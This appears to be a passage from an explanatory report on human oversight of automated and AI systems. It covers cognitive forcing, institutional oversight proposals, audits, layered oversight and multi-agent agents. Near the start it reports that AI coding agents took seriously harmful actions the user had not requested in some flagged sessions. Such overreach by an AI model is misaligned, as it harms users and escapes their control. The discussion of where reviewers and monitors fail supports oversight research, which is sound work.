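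Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users who chose auto mode may have been doing different kinds of work.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscriptions, so a classifier now does most of the checking that users did before. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Human review may be more useful at the planning stage, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than the agent's mistakes, but they suggest that people read plans more carefully than individual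 commands.

### Deciding before seeing the system's output

In many public offices, software gives its assessment first and an official then confirms or changes it. Catalan prison officials use a system called RisCanvi this way to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The system does not display the 18% figure, so officials probably do not know it.

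Reversing the order is a form of "cognitive forcing", making people think before they can accept an answer. In an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and choose a replacement. When the AI was wrong, people who had made their own decision first did better than those who saw the AI's answer first. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. It most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, though those who enjoy it less may need the protection more.

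Agudo and colleagues simulated the work of a court. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. A fictitious AI gave assessments that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Across two experiments, people judged less accurately when they saw the wrong assessment before giving their own opinion.

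This result is partly built into the design, because advice cannot influence a judgment already made. An office also needs to know what people do after they see the advice, and the evidence on that is mixed. In an experiment by Green and Chen, described by Agudo and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made a prediction first and could then revise it. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. Reading the images first also made little difference in the Milan mammography experiment.

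People may trust the AI more than themselves. In a study by Cîrlig and colleagues, radiology residents rated each mammogram before they saw the AI's assessment. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said they did so because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. This was the main reason they gave when they changed only how confident they were.

#### The cost in time

Judging every case from scratch uses up some of the time the system was meant to save. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases, the system errs in 5% of them, and an independent first judgment adds three minutes per case, or 500 hours in total. If this raises the catch rate from 40% to 50%, reviewers catch 50 more errors, and each takes ten hours of extra work. That could be very worthwhile in cancer screening but would be absurd for comments on a news site. If the system erred in only 1% of cases, each additional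 error caught would take 50 hours.

Reviewers may also dislike the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A busy clerk could enter a random first answer to get to the system's output.

The method does not suit every task. It is little help to a nurse responding to a sepsis alarm, because the alarm is often the reason the nurse looks at the patient. A programmer who had to write the code before seeing an agent's version would have little use for the agent.

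#### A record of the first judgment

Recording a reviewer's first judgment can also help detect automation bias, even if it does not improve the final decision. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, suggests doing this when time is not critical. If a reviewer repeatedly gives up correct first answers for wrong AI answers, the record provides direct evidence of over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier considered such evidence very hard to obtain for a lawsuit.

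To look more careful to a jury, a hospital might have radiologists read scans before the AI marks them. It could compare the records of these readings with the correct diagnoses to see whether the practice also benefits patients.

The first judgment requires knowledge of the case but not of the system. When that judgment and the system's output disagree, the reviewer has to decide which to believe, and it helps to know how often the system is right about cases of that kind.

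### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would require agencies to prove that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm for important decisions. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however well people supervised them. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much individual discretion the decision requires.

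| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with an algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with an algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. The arithmetic supports this, because when an algorithm is rarely wrong, an overseer who overrides even a small share of its correct outputs can add more errors than they fix.

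If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also has to show that the combination improves decisions. Developers would first run quick experiments on laypeople to find obvious problems and possible remedies, then test the people who would do the work. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if these tests went well, and would keep monitoring how staff used it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

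Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for cities is a Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. National agencies could publish their plans, take comments and explain how they responded.

Green would reverse the burden of proof by assuming that human oversight does not work until an agency shows that it does. Under this proposal, if an agency adopted a flawed algorithm without evidence that its staff could oversee it, its leaders could not fairly blame the staff when oversight failed. Staff would still be accountable for failures they could reasonably have prevented.

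Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before adoption, so there is little direct evidence about how well the whole arrangement would work. The experiments in this field at least show that such tests are possible and can produce unwelcome results.

#### Institutions can misunderstand systems too

Moving the oversight duty from an individual to an institution helps only if the institution knows more or has better incentives. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged very little with the society. An external advisory group had no power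 to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and often sent debt notices without adequate review. Staff had the formal power to correct the notices, but managers set targets for how many they issued. A better-informed overseer there would still have been under pressure to approve the notices.

An institution can mishandle a test of its own staff. *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999), a US government audit, found that the Federal Aviation Administration had not given sufficient instructions for running threat image projection or sufficient guidance on its settings, and had failed to control the use of restricted passwords. Hit rates from such a programme may depend more on the settings than on the screeners' performance.

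Public review could have exposed some of these problems earlier, but it depends on good evidence. A hospital board that had seen only Epic's own accuracy figures might well have approved the company's first sepsis model. Green's proposal would therefore be stronger if someone other than the provider or the agency ran the tests. Members of a council or board would have to ask whether the tests had measured the right outcome, but they would not need to understand how the model works internally.

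#### Johann Laux's checks on the overseers

The legal scholar Johann Laux starts from the assumption that overseers themselves may be biased, mistaken or self-interested. In a 2023 article, which EDPS summarises, Laux proposes six principles for checking them:

- organisations justify their use of the system in detailed reports;
- overseers serve limited terms or rotate;
- several people or bodies share decisions;
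- each oversight body has a narrowly defined mandate;
- people can challenge the arrangements in court;
- organisations disclose how oversight works and publish the results of tests of its performance.

Publishing test results would do the most to show whether overseers catch errors. It would also make symbolic oversight harder to hide, because an organisation would have to publish a poor result or admit that it had not run a test.

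Other principles involve trade-offs. Rotating overseers makes them less likely to grow too close to the provider or their employer, but it also removes them just as they are learning where the system fails. Shared decisions can cancel out individual biases but not a bias everyone shares. The EDPS warns that Laux's approach may fail where an organisation's norms are biased. For example, the recruiters and bankers Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed did not want to challenge their employers' guidelines, and a panel of such people might have been just as reluctant.

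Laux acknowledges that these principles would not guarantee risk-free AI and describes them as "a general scaffolding" for local arrangements.

### Audits, samples and layers of oversight

Much of the EDPS paper describes practical measures that organisations could introduce without a new law. It recommends regular external audits that examine the staff as well as the software, including how often staff follow the system, whether they have enough time, and whether the workplace discourages disagreement. Where staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations, the paper advises the organisation to treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

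EDPS also recommends training staff with examples of the system's failures and teaching them how to respond. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* similarly recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice. The examples would have to come from the system that staff will use.

Some measures are meant to keep overseers attentive. "Awareness checkpoints" interrupt routine work with a short question or a simulated fault. The "four-eyes principle" has a second person check important decisions, either after the first person or at the same time.

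An organisation with too many decisions to review could check a sample, but the sample might miss problems that affect small groups. If a fault affects 50 people and the organisation reviews a random 1% of decisions, the sample has a 61% chance of including none of them. EDPS therefore suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is uncertain, and making sure the sample covers different groups. Sampling also comes too late for people a decision has already harmed. Appeals and feedback from affected people can reveal errors the sample missed.

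The EDPS supports its advice mainly with examples of failure and does not estimate how many errors each measure would prevent. It calls for standard ways to measure how well human oversight performs, which organisations would need in order to compare the measures.

#### Three layers of oversight

The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues divides oversight into layers so that the person reviewing a single output isn't responsible for all of it. In real-time oversight, someone can correct or stop an output before it causes harm. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns over days or weeks, and what they find can lead to retraining or redesign. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one report, a developer might notice the software getting worse, and a compliance officer might require the hospital to have it retrained.

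This division could have helped the Polish clerks, who could change one person's profile but could not easily see whether the program was wrong about a whole group. The division works only if information passes between the layers.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for organisations to record each overseer's tasks, authority and knowledge, the system's known failure modes, and the available interventions. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling it in revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This can expose such gaps before anyone is harmed, but a completed form does not prove that either overseer catches errors.

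#### Systems with many agents

Gaube and colleagues are least confident about applying the framework to multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents work together. The agents' interactions can produce behaviour that is hard to predict or interpret. The researchers warn that real-time oversight of such systems "may be infeasible" and suggest that the systems may also need guardrails, set before deployment, that limit what they can do.

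Anthropic's experiment strengthens this doubt. Its testers supervised a single agent, and after 50 requests they caught about one dangerous command in 20. If ten agents sent requests to the same person, that person would reach 50 requests much sooner and have to work out how the agents' actions affected each other. Limits on which files, accounts and payments an agent can access do not depend on that person's attention, but whoever sets them has to understand what the agents could do with that access.

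### What the overseer still has to understand

The proposals differ in how much they require the overseer to know about the system.

| Proposal | What the overseer must know about the system | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Nothing in particular, if the results are good | That the catch rate is high enough and the false override rate low enough |
| Judgment before output | How far to trust the system in a disagreement | That better final decisions justify the extra time |
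| Green's institutional oversight | Whatever tests show to be necessary | That the algorithm is suitable and staff can oversee it |
| Laux's principles | No fixed amount | That oversight performs as the organisation claims |
| EDPS's training and audits | The system's abilities, limits and common failures | That staff can and do challenge its outputs |
| Gaube and colleagues' framework | Enough to recognise a risk and choose a response | That oversight reduces harm |

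Evidence that overseers perform well can be more useful than evidence that they understand the system. The coloured warnings about ChatGPT's advice, for example, improved physicians' scores without requiring them to understand why the advice was wrong. An office that tested only its reviewers' understanding might have rejected these warnings even though they worked.

Understanding an AI system matters more when an overseer cannot check all of its output. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look where the AI was likely to be wrong, which required knowing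 its strengths and weaknesses. The study examined the experts' needs and did not test whether this knowledge helped them catch more errors.

Test results can also go out of date. If a provider updates its software, reviewers who caught 60% of the old version's errors may catch far fewer of the new version's. A hospital that relies on proof of performance therefore must repeat its tests after every major update, and someone there has to understand the system well enough to choose new errors to insert.
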